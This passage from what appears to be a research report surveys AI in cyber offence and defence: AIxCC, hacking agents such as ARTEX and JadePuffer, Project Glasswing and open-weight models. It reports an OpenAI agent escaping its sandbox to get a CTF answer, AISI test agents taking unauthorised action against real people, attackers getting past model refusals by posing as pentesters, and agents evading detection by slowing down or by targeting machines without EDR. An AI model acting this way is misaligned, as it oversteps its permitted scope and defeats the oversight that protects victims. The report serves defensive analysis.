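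According to DARPA, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the final and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower rates for the final, with 54 of 70 flaws found (77%) and 43 patched (61%). The higher rates fit the same counts if the organisers later reduced the total from 70 to 63. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

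The finalists released their systems as open source, so any maintainer can in principle run them. The contest showed what the systems could do in 2025, but there is little public evidence of how much anyone outside the teams has used them since, or how much they have helped defenders. Even Metasploit eventually needed an owner to fund its development, and a system that coordinates many language models is probably harder to maintain.

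### Should defenders train AI to attack?

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should train AI agents as attackers. They reason that skilled attackers are scarce, so they have concentrated on valuable targets or used the same crude attack on everyone. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of small targets, and even a low success rate could be profitable. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a break-in costs $2,000 on average, and the attacker profits if the average victim yields more than that.

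They argue that AI developers' safeguards cannot prevent this, because an attacker can download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing. Such models are not far behind. AISI found one comparable to a leading closed model released five months earlier. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need attacking agents of their own to predict what criminals' agents will do, and they propose three steps:

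1. Researchers should build tests that cover a whole attack, including parts that existing benchmarks leave out, such as combining several exploits and controlling compromised machines.
2. Developers should train agents on practice ranges, where a program can check whether an attack worked, instead of having them follow procedures written by experts.
3. The attacking agents should stay inside isolated, closely monitored ranges. Developers would use records of their attacks to produce patches and tests, and to train separate agents that can only defend. Only the defensive agents would be released.

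Here, defenders reuse an attack tool but keep it private. The obvious risk is that it leaks, as Cobalt Strike did. An agent can also cause harm without being stolen. In July 2026, agents in a routine AISI test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. The incident shows that even a specialist institute may give up isolation to make a test realistic, but it does not show that an isolated range would fail.

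It is also unclear whether defenders need to train AI models specifically to attack. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws, and that the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater independence. The AI Cyber Challenge got useful patches by rewarding teams for finding and repairing flaws. There is a stronger case for training models to act as attackers after a break-in, because defenders could use records of an agent moving through a network to write and test detection rules. The practice networks would need the monitoring and active defences that AISI was still adding in May 2026.

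## AI hacking agents: what defenders can still recognise

The AI systems that solve CTF puzzles can also attack real networks, and both criminals and state-backed groups now use them for this. A hacking agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out an attack or a penetration test. An analyst can write a detection rule for an ordinary exploit by running it once and recording what it does. An agent may act differently on every run, so one recording shows only some of what it might do. But an agent still has to get into a network, look around and take something, and the analysts of the Confluence case would recognise most of what investigators have seen agents do.

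### Model, program, tools and memory

Suppose a tester asks an agent whether an outsider could break into a company's wiki.

1. The program around the model sends it the goal and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a command, such as a scan of the server.
3. The program runs the command and sends the output back.
4. The output shows an old version of the wiki with a known flaw, so the model's next command tries to exploit it. The loop continues until the model reports success or the program reaches a limit.

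A long test produces more output than the model can process at once, so the program keeps a memory, a condensed record of the machines, passwords and failed attempts so far.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source agents against the same practice targets in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*. On easy and medium targets, simple loops did about as well as designs that divided the work among several specialised agents. Two general-purpose coding assistants with only short instructions beat most of the purpose-built agents. An attacker may therefore not need a recognisable hacking program, which would leave defenders with less to write signatures for.

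Each part leaves different traces:

| Part | Trace | Who can see it | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Requests to the company that runs the model | That company | Run an open-weight model privately |
| Surrounding program | Order and speed of the steps, and sometimes a control page open to the internet | The victim, or anyone who scans for such pages | Edit the program or hide the page |
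| Tools | The same traffic, files and log entries as when a person runs them | The victim | Use another tool or have the model write new code |
| Memory | Notes on targets and stolen passwords | Investigators who obtain the attacker's server | Delete or encrypt the notes |

The victim mostly sees the tools at work, and defenders have decades of experience with those.

### Old tools, new code and valid logins

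Some agents do little more than operate older tools. *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) describes an agent that scans a network with Nmap, a common free scanner, and looks up each service it finds in a fixed table of 41 entries, each of which names a Metasploit exploit and a payload. The language model suggests an exploit only when the table has no match, and the program then checks that the suggestion is a real Metasploit module. A small, free model is good enough for this job, and a run takes about 22 minutes.

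On the victim's network, this would look like somebody using Metasploit quickly. The Emerging Threats rules that matched Metasploit's traffic in the Confluence and ActiveMQ cases should match it here too, unless the user changes the payloads.

Other agents can work without such tools. When Peng and colleagues reduced the tool set of an agent called CyberStrikeAI, its score hardly changed. Agents that lacked a specialised tool wrote Python code to do the same task, although this worked less well on hard targets. A detection signature for the missing tool would not match that code.

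A detection rule for a known flaw could still match a new exploit, because the exploit has to meet the same requirements as earlier ones. In Encore's tests, exploits by many authors nearly always requested the same web address. A model that writes its own exploit for a known flaw will probably have to request that address too. Some steps after the break-in are also hard to avoid. An intruder who wants passwords from lsass has to read its memory, whoever wrote the program, and an intruder who steals data has to transfer it out of the network.

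Agents can also get in without an exploit. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source agent framework, to search GitHub for secrets, the passwords programs use to log in to each other. Developers sometimes publish these by accident. The agents then logged in as the program and continued the attack. These logins were valid, so a defender would have had to notice the application behaving unusually. That is possible, but applications also change their behaviour for innocent reasons.

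### Three bounds on a tool

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that agents differ in kind from earlier attack tools. Older tools had three bounds: their possible actions could be listed, their settings limited what they could affect, and only people with some skill could use them. Some older tools lacked one of these bounds, but the other two compensated, whereas agents loosen all three at once.

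| Tool | Actions | Impact | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Open, since nobody can list in advance what it will find | Bounded, since it only reports faults | Bounded by the computing equipment it needs |
| Metasploit | Bounded by its collection of modules | Bounded by the user's choice of target | Open to many more people |
| Agent | Open | Open | Open |

Some of the older limits were weaker than the table suggests. Anyone can download a fuzzer, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out, and a fault it reports becomes dangerous once somebody writes an exploit for it. Metasploit's user chooses the target, but a payload such as Meterpreter then lets that user do almost anything to it. An agent's designer can also restore limits. PentestChain, for example, takes most of its attacks from the fixed table and scans only addresses on an approved list, though an attacker could edit the list.

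The argument is strongest for an agent's actions. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier could cover all of Metasploit 2.7 by recording every usable exploit with every payload, but no number of recordings could cover every action an agent might take.

An agent can also change without anyone editing its code, because its user can swap in a better model. Happe and colleagues report that cochise, an academic agent, became 16 to 25 times as successful with the models released around November 2025. Tests of an agent's traces may therefore go out of date as soon as a new model appears.

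The lack of a fixed list also makes it harder to warn defenders early. SATAN's test versions helped response teams by showing which weaknesses the program would probe, but an agent's author has no such list to share. In responsible disclosure, a researcher warns the maker of a flawed product before publishing. Happe and colleagues consider this practically infeasible for agents.

One example cited for impact is a test in which an OpenAI agent, assigned a capture-the-flag puzzle, broke out of its isolated environment and into the systems behind the contest to get the answer. A person could have done the same with Metasploit, but would have had to choose to attack those systems.

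### JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig published an analysis of a clumsy ransomware attack it named JadePuffer. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026), Sysdig considers it the first publicly documented ransomware operation in which an AI agent carried out the work from reconnaissance to encryption.

The agent got in through CVE-2025-3248, a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It later exploited a flaw from 2021, according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, and switched to another method when something failed. It left its ransom demand in a new database table instead of the usual text file.

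Defenders could have recognised much of this. Both flaws had public CVE numbers, so owners could have patched them and analysts could have written detection rules for them. Searching for passwords, creating a database table and encrypting files can all leave log entries if the right logging is on. Quickly changing method after each failure may be more typical of agents, but determined people do it too, so it would be a poor basis for a rule by itself.

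Scholes (2026) reports in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thought the attack was less automatic than the headlines implied, since a person still directed the model, and did so unskilfully. The attacker gave no bitcoin address for the ransom, so the victim could not have paid, and had not stored the decryption keys, so payment would not have recovered the data. An unskilled person nevertheless managed a destructive attack, which supports Happe and colleagues on the third bound. This is a single case, though, and the later accounts rely heavily on Sysdig's.

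### ARTEX

A developer called Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised testing. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The framework has no model of its own, so its user must connect one. The attackers' servers that investigators examined mostly used cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek, which did not refuse when the user described the work as a penetration test.

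The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a wider count of 8,427 between June and late November, 90% of them first seen after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and red teams. Defenders also found Cobalt Strike servers by scanning for control pages, and anyone could have installed the free ARTEX software to learn what its control page looks like.

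The FBI's alert sorts ARTEX's observed behaviour by ATT&CK technique, and nearly all of it matched existing entries. The agents sent hundreds of requests to guess the names of web pages, tested what stolen cloud accounts were allowed to do, and searched for passwords in files. They installed existing remote-control programs, including AdaptixC2, which Recorded Future was already tracking. The victim's endpoint protection blocked one set of attempts to reach domain controllers by passing stolen hashes and tickets.

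In at least one intrusion, the agents also responded to defences by listing Windows machines that did not run CrowdStrike's detection product. Good detection rules on most computers help little if an agent can quickly find the few that have none.

The FBI's public alert came only on 13 November, about four months after the release and at least ten weeks after the first known misuse. In the meantime, existing rules and blocks on certain techniques protected some victims because the agents relied on older methods.

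### Faster, cheaper and noisy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion on 24 November, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker would not already have. Established security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) also says that the frameworks change neither attackers' techniques nor the flaws they target.

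These findings cover a few months of attacks, often with cheap models, and do not establish a limit on what AI agents can do. Google has reported a framework that turned flaws into working attacks without human help (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). That is compatible with the NCSC's finding if the flaws were already known, since only the exploit code would be new. But Happe and colleagues cite tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exploited previously unknown flaws. In December, the NCSC itself used stronger language in a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

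For now, defenders can recognise AI hacking agents by how fast they act. The NCSC calls their activity noisy and easy to detect, and CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. A rule that detects bursts works much like Courtney did in 1995, and an attacker can likewise evade it by slowing down.

An agent that sends 500 requests at ten a second finishes in 50 seconds and stands out. At one request a minute, it needs eight hours and 20 minutes and may stay below the rule's threshold. A human attacker would find that tedious, but an agent can work on hundreds of other targets in the meantime. Slowing down therefore has little downside for the attacker, except that it gives the defender more time to act. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter.

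The harder problem is how little time defenders have to respond. The FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. The human intruder in the ActiveMQ case was even faster the second time, but already had a password and knew the network.

Suppose an alert appears ten minutes into a three-hour attack. An analyst opens it an hour later and needs another hour to get permission to disconnect the server. That leaves 50 minutes before the attack ends. If the attack takes only one hour, it ends before the analyst opens the alert. A better detection rule could make the alert appear at most ten minutes sooner.

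Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, makes the same point in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026). An alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. Defenders can prepare for this without predicting what an agent will do. Roth recommends limiting what outsiders can reach to the minimum people need for their work. CISA advises organisations to choose in advance who may carry out containment steps, and to approve and test them before an attack.

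Decoys could help defenders tell agents from people. Happe and colleagues note that an agent can mistake hidden text on a website for instructions. A defender could hide a harmless instruction on a decoy server, such as one to request a particular page. Ordinary scanners and human visitors would have little reason to request that page. Attackers could learn to filter out such text, and an agent that ignored it would look like any other visitor.

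### A detector against a program that adapts

The description "noisy" comes from an incident responder, not from a measured detection rate. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) measured how well behavioural detection works against malware that adapts, but the malware was a small trained program, not a language model.

The program started with its code already running on the victim's machine. It had to read files, survive a restart and send data out. It imitated common utilities, slowed down when it detected a defence, and after repeated alerts replaced itself with a copy that had a different name and file.

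In one test, it finished these tasks undetected while four detection products ran on the same machine. One was Suricata with 52,151 Emerging Threats rules, but many of those rules look for exploits, and the test did not include a break-in. The other products were also weaker than they could have been, since one had only 25 rules and Luo had switched off the cloud analysis in Microsoft's. Luo also had to correct the program's disguise after it matched a commercial behavioural rule.

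Luo's own detector describes each event on a machine by eight properties, such as its timing, and learns which combinations are normal. It caught the program 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.84% of harmless activity. At that rate, checking 10,000 harmless programs a day would produce 384 false alarms, far more than the analysts in the hospital example could open.

Luo then let the two sides compete over several rounds. The defence searched for the malware every 90 seconds and shut down what it found. Later variants took their settings from those that had survived.

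| Defence | Variants tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List of known bad items | 12 combinations of variant and defence strength | No alerts |
| Behavioural detector | 9 variants | All nine shut down |
| Behavioural detector, two rounds later | 1 new variant, run three times | Survived every run undetected and finished its tasks |

The surviving variant spaced its actions more irregularly and installed itself in an ordinary folder instead of a hidden one. Luo had predicted both ways of escaping in an analysis of the detector. The defence shut down a suspicious program only if it was running from a hidden, deleted or temporary location, because an earlier version had mistaken regular system activity for malware. This precaution against false alarms may therefore have helped the variant escape.

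This contest shows that behavioural detection can work where signatures fail, but can stop working after a few rounds. The 93% is not an estimate of how often defenders would catch a language model agent, because one person built both sides and a quiet 600-kilobyte program has little in common with ARTEX. A comparable test for language model agents would run several of them, with different models, on monitored networks full of ordinary activity. It would also have to tell some agents to avoid attention.

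### Will researchers publish less?

Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's attack simulation team, thinks that AI will weaken the habit of sharing that defenders depend on when they reuse attack tools. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he explains that one person used to publish a technique, another built a tool and a third wrote the detection rules. Less experienced attackers needed time to set up a lab and fix their mistakes, and defenders used that delay to catch up.

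Public posts, code and talks now become training data for AI models, which can help unskilled attackers apply them immediately. Fussell therefore expects researchers to move their most advanced work into private groups. Techniques would stay effective for longer, and defenders inside those groups would learn about them earlier. Newcomers would find it harder to learn, and companies that base their detection rules on public research would need private partners.

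Capable attackers were already fast years before language models. In the honeypot study of Metasploit, attacks peaked the day after an exploit came out. Detection rules have usually come weeks after an exploit. If AI removes a delay, it is mainly the one that held back amateurs, and JadePuffer suggests that this is happening.

Peng and colleagues' tests support a narrower version of the argument. Published exploit code helped the agents they tested much more than published descriptions did. In about 57% of attempts on targets with a known flaw, the agents identified the right CVE but failed to build a working exploit. Collections of background knowledge often made agents worse, and helped reliably only when they contained tested proofs of concept for specific flaws. Researchers could give agents less help by describing a flaw without releasing the exploit, but defenders would also lose details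 that official descriptions usually omit. Better models may also soon need the code less.

There is little evidence that researchers are already sharing less. Fussell mentions conference speakers who leave out their full code, tools shared only with known testers, and vendors that vet their customers, but gives no numbers. None of these practices is new. Farmer and Venema kept their more intrusive tools private in 1995, and Cobalt Strike's makers vetted buyers long before ChatGPT. Luo withheld the details of the adaptive malware but released the detector. Developers have still published many new agent frameworks, including ARTEX, and Peng and colleagues released their test logs.

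One way to test Fussell's forecast is to measure what share of each year's serious flaws receive a public exploit, and how soon. Shoaib and colleagues' count of public Python exploits combines several years, so it cannot show a trend. If the share is lower for newer flaws, even after allowing for the time exploits take to appear, Fussell is probably right.

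## Project Glasswing and open-weight models: using AI capability for defence

Anyone can download an open-weight model or Metasploit, but a defender learns much less from studying the model. The analysts in the Confluence case could find the line in secretsdump's source code that named its leftover file. A model's weights are billions of numbers with no readable attack commands among them, because the model generates its commands as it runs. A signature for the weights file would be easy to write but nearly useless, because the attacker doesn't keep that file on the victim's machine.

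Defenders mostly reuse a model's capability rather than recordings of its work because, as with hacking agents, recordings are only samples of what it might do. A model that finds and exploits flaws for an attacker can also search a company's own code, test its network or analyse the logs of an intrusion. The benefit to defenders therefore depends largely on who can use the best models, and when.

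### Early access for selected firms

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software and open-source software. The 12 launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries followed in June. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and pledged $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

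Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, guesses where the code might fail, tests the guess and returns a report with a working exploit. The model scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws into exploits, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure comes from the company that makes the model, and it does not show how many of the flaws were fixed.

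### Firms with and without the model

Mosk used public records of disclosed flaws to compare the 13 firms that had access by May with two groups that did not:

- The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms barred companies controlled from China, so none of them could join at any stage. This comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after it.
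- The second group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet. They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but some may have gained access in June, so the comparison ends in May.

The method compares the growth in disclosures between the two groups. If disclosures tripled in the group with access and rose by half in the other, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

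The firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about four per firm per month to 32, which is the most direct evidence that the model was finding new ones. The firms do not seem to have been clearing a backlog, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

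Two of Mosk's checks gave smaller effects. In the first, disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to the large non-Chinese firms, and the statistical evidence was weaker. However, this comparison covers only April and May, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. The second check allowed for a separate rise from February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a generally available model that Chinese firms could not use. This reduced the estimated effect of Mythos Preview from 120% to about 63%. Mythos Preview caused part of that earlier rise, because the partners were already using it in March, but some of the gain may have come from models that many other defenders could use.

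Outside researchers, who had no access to the model, shifted their efforts towards other firms' code. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend, but the shift suggests that firms without the model also received some of the benefit.

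### Did repairs keep up?

Finding twice as many flaws could have left engineers with too little time to fix them. Mosk checked for this using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when it does so. Vendors with access fixed these flaws as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still typically took a day to pass fixes on to their users.

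Both measures leave out flaws that nobody had yet fixed and disclosed, and there may have been many. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. From April to September, the 13 firms together published roughly 1,100 more flaws a month than before. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about nine months. The comparison is rough, because the partners also searched other people's open-source code, and firms can fix flaws in their own online services without publishing them. It still suggests that repair, more than discovery, was beginning to limit what defenders gained.

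### A smaller share but no fewer attacks

Attackers also learn from each disclosure where to look. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws within a month of publication. Mosk found that this share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share. But he found no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

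Both can be true because the total is larger. Suppose some firms publish 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit six of them. If a model then helps the firms find 600 more and attackers exploit none of those, the total rises to 1,000 but the number exploited stays at six.

| | Flaws published | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| After | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |

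The share has fallen by 0.9 points, yet attackers exploit as many flaws as ever. Mosk calls this dilution.

Dilution also complicates the evidence on zero-days, the flaws that attackers are already using when the vendor discloses them. The chance that a disclosed flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Vendors learn of many zero-days because somebody notices an attack, whereas a flaw found by searching code usually has no attack connected with it. Disclosing many more flaws found by searching code therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically, so the fall does not by itself show that defenders were finding flaws before attackers could.

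The number of zero-days should fall if defenders are finding the same flaws before attackers do, but so far it has not. It may fall later, because attackers probably developed most of that summer's zero-days before April. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see in half a year.

A more modest finding is better supported: publishing so many extra flaws did not visibly help attackers. A standard scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose about as fast as disclosures, which gives rule writers and programs such as Encore more code to work from. Confirmed exploitation did not rise with them, but the numbers are small enough that they rule out only a doubling of attacks, not a moderate change. Mosk describes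 even the fall in the share of flaws exploited as suggestive, because only 13 firms had access. Relative to the Chinese firms, that fall was no longer statistically significant after three months.

The study also shows when vendors released fixes but not when customers installed them. Between release and installation, a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the fixes were public but before users had received them. More disclosures therefore make software safer only for people who receive updates promptly.

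### The Hugging Face investigation

Unlike a planned search of a firm's own code, an investigation begins without warning and requires a model to handle material from a real attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected the intrusion. The investigators then wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

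Hugging Face's team first sent the attack log to leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also meant that this analysis did not send the log, or the credentials in it, outside the company.

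Five days after that account appeared, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been a combination of its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. Other closed models, with their safeguards in place, had refused to help investigate the intrusion.

OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for defenders. If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a programme, it might have avoided the refusals, but it would still have had to send the log to another company. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

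Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and this is one investigation with no measured comparison. But GLM-5.2 does seem to have suited the job. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it roughly equal to leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Safeguards can also let attackers through. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes an unskilled hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in attacks on at least 14 companies while claiming to be doing authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten policy violations between them. A real investigator and a criminal can send the same text, so a provider has to know something about the customer to tell them apart.

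### Several months behind

A closed model gives selected defenders an advantage only until attackers can get a comparable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Open-weight models were also cheaper. One long run on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek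 V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview, which brought one of the largest jumps in ability AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but significantly behind the strongest closed US models. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview.

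The next candidate, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better than GLM-5.2 but remained behind the best US models. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench, it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

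Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had little to gain by exaggerating the ability of a rival's model, except perhaps as an argument for restrictions. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's estimate for the research group Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with models from shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, so it may not have equalled Mythos Preview in every respect.

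Models a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion only months earlier, failed every time.

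### Saxe's warning about GLM-5.2

Saxe had cited Metasploit in arguing against restrictions on Mythos, but was alarmed by GLM-5.2. Until then, attackers who wanted a leading model had to send their requests to the company that ran it. Even if they got around its safeguards, they left a record that could later expose their methods and targets. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this had helped limit attackers' use of AI agents. A group could now run a nearly equivalent model on eight high-end processors in a warehouse and retrain it to stop refusing, with no outside company watching. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

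The record may have deterred careful attackers more than careless ones. The hacker Uren described kept using closed models and even edited a résumé on the server used for the attacks. The attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's models, but secrecy may not have been the reason, since these models were also cheap and complied with requests.

Saxe proposed spreading AI among defenders and the companies that make their products, even if this sometimes gave attackers access to closed models too. This is compatible with the warning, because Saxe wanted defenders to use models that run on the developers' servers, where staff watch for misuse. Saxe's case for openness is therefore an argument for wide access, and offers little support for releasing weights.

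Z.ai argues for open weights by presenting GLM-5.3 as useful to defenders. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. But Z.ai could have searched for flaws without publishing the weights, so the benefit of open release has to come from other defenders, as it did at Hugging Face.

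The harm is also hard to measure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. Lambert's evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month or so after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical flaws followed in October. Lambert still largely defended the claim, but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might undersell the turbulence and expense ahead. The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks reported by the NCSC began in September, soon after the GLM-5.3 release, but ARTEX was spreading at the same time, and nobody has worked out how much either contributed.

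### Differential access

Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access programme are both examples of differential access, a proposal to give defenders stronger or less restricted AI than the general public has, or to give it to them sooner. The main alternatives differ as follows:

| | Early access for chosen firms | Vetted access to a hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Organisations the developer selects | Defenders who apply and pass the checks | Anyone with suitable equipment |
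| When? | Before general release | After approval, so ideally before an incident | On release, at the same time as attackers |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row matters most if a release turns out to be a mistake. AISI points out that anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights and share copies, and the developer cannot later undo this. GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak to begin with. Fasano and colleagues got around them in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

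Vetting may work better for hosted models than it did for Cobalt Strike, because customers get an account that the developer can close rather than a copy that could leak. Somebody could still steal the model's weights, but the developer has to guard them in far fewer places.

Defenders can also lose access to a model. Saxe complained that the United States had shut down Mythos because it could find zero-days, even though defenders were using such models to fix flaws far faster than attackers were exploiting new ones. Nobody could have taken the open-weight GLM-5.2 away from Hugging Face during its investigation.

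Somebody also has to choose which defenders get the model. Anthropic sensibly chose makers of widely used software, because a fix to a browser or operating system protects many customers who never use the model themselves. But Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control. People outside those countries also use Chinese routers and cameras, and criminals already build large networks of hijacked ones.

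Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for everyone being able to run a model as good as Mythos at their desk. That is a good reason not to rely on restrictions for long, but the temporary head start they give defenders is useful because attackers will catch up.

Its value depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Glasswing's launch. At 1,100 extra disclosures a month, the 13 firms would by then have published fewer than half as many flaws as Anthropic's partners found in the first month. Defenders may have fixed some of the others without disclosing them, but an attacker with GLM-5.3 could start searching for the rest.

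## Was defensive reuse the reason openness helped?

Cable, Black and Saxe believe that open attack tools did defenders more good than harm. If defensive reuse is the reason, defenders must have learned something from the tools, acted on it in time and kept the benefit when attackers changed the tools. The nine cases show some of this, but much of the lasting protection came from vendors fixing their own products, sometimes before anyone had published an attack.

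### The cases side by side

| Tool | Who could get it | What defenders made | How long it took | Did it survive changes to the tool? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | Anyone, after response teams had test versions | Repair instructions and the Courtney detector | Ready a week before release | Repairs did; Courtney missed slow scans | None |
| Metasploit | Anyone | Penetration tests and retests | Median of 37 days to fix a serious test finding (2024) | Yes, once the owner patches the flaw | Owners fix about half of high-risk findings |
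| Public exploits | Anyone | Detection rules | Median of 22 days after the exploit | Rules for the flaw often do; rules for one exploit seldom do | Detection rates in tests |
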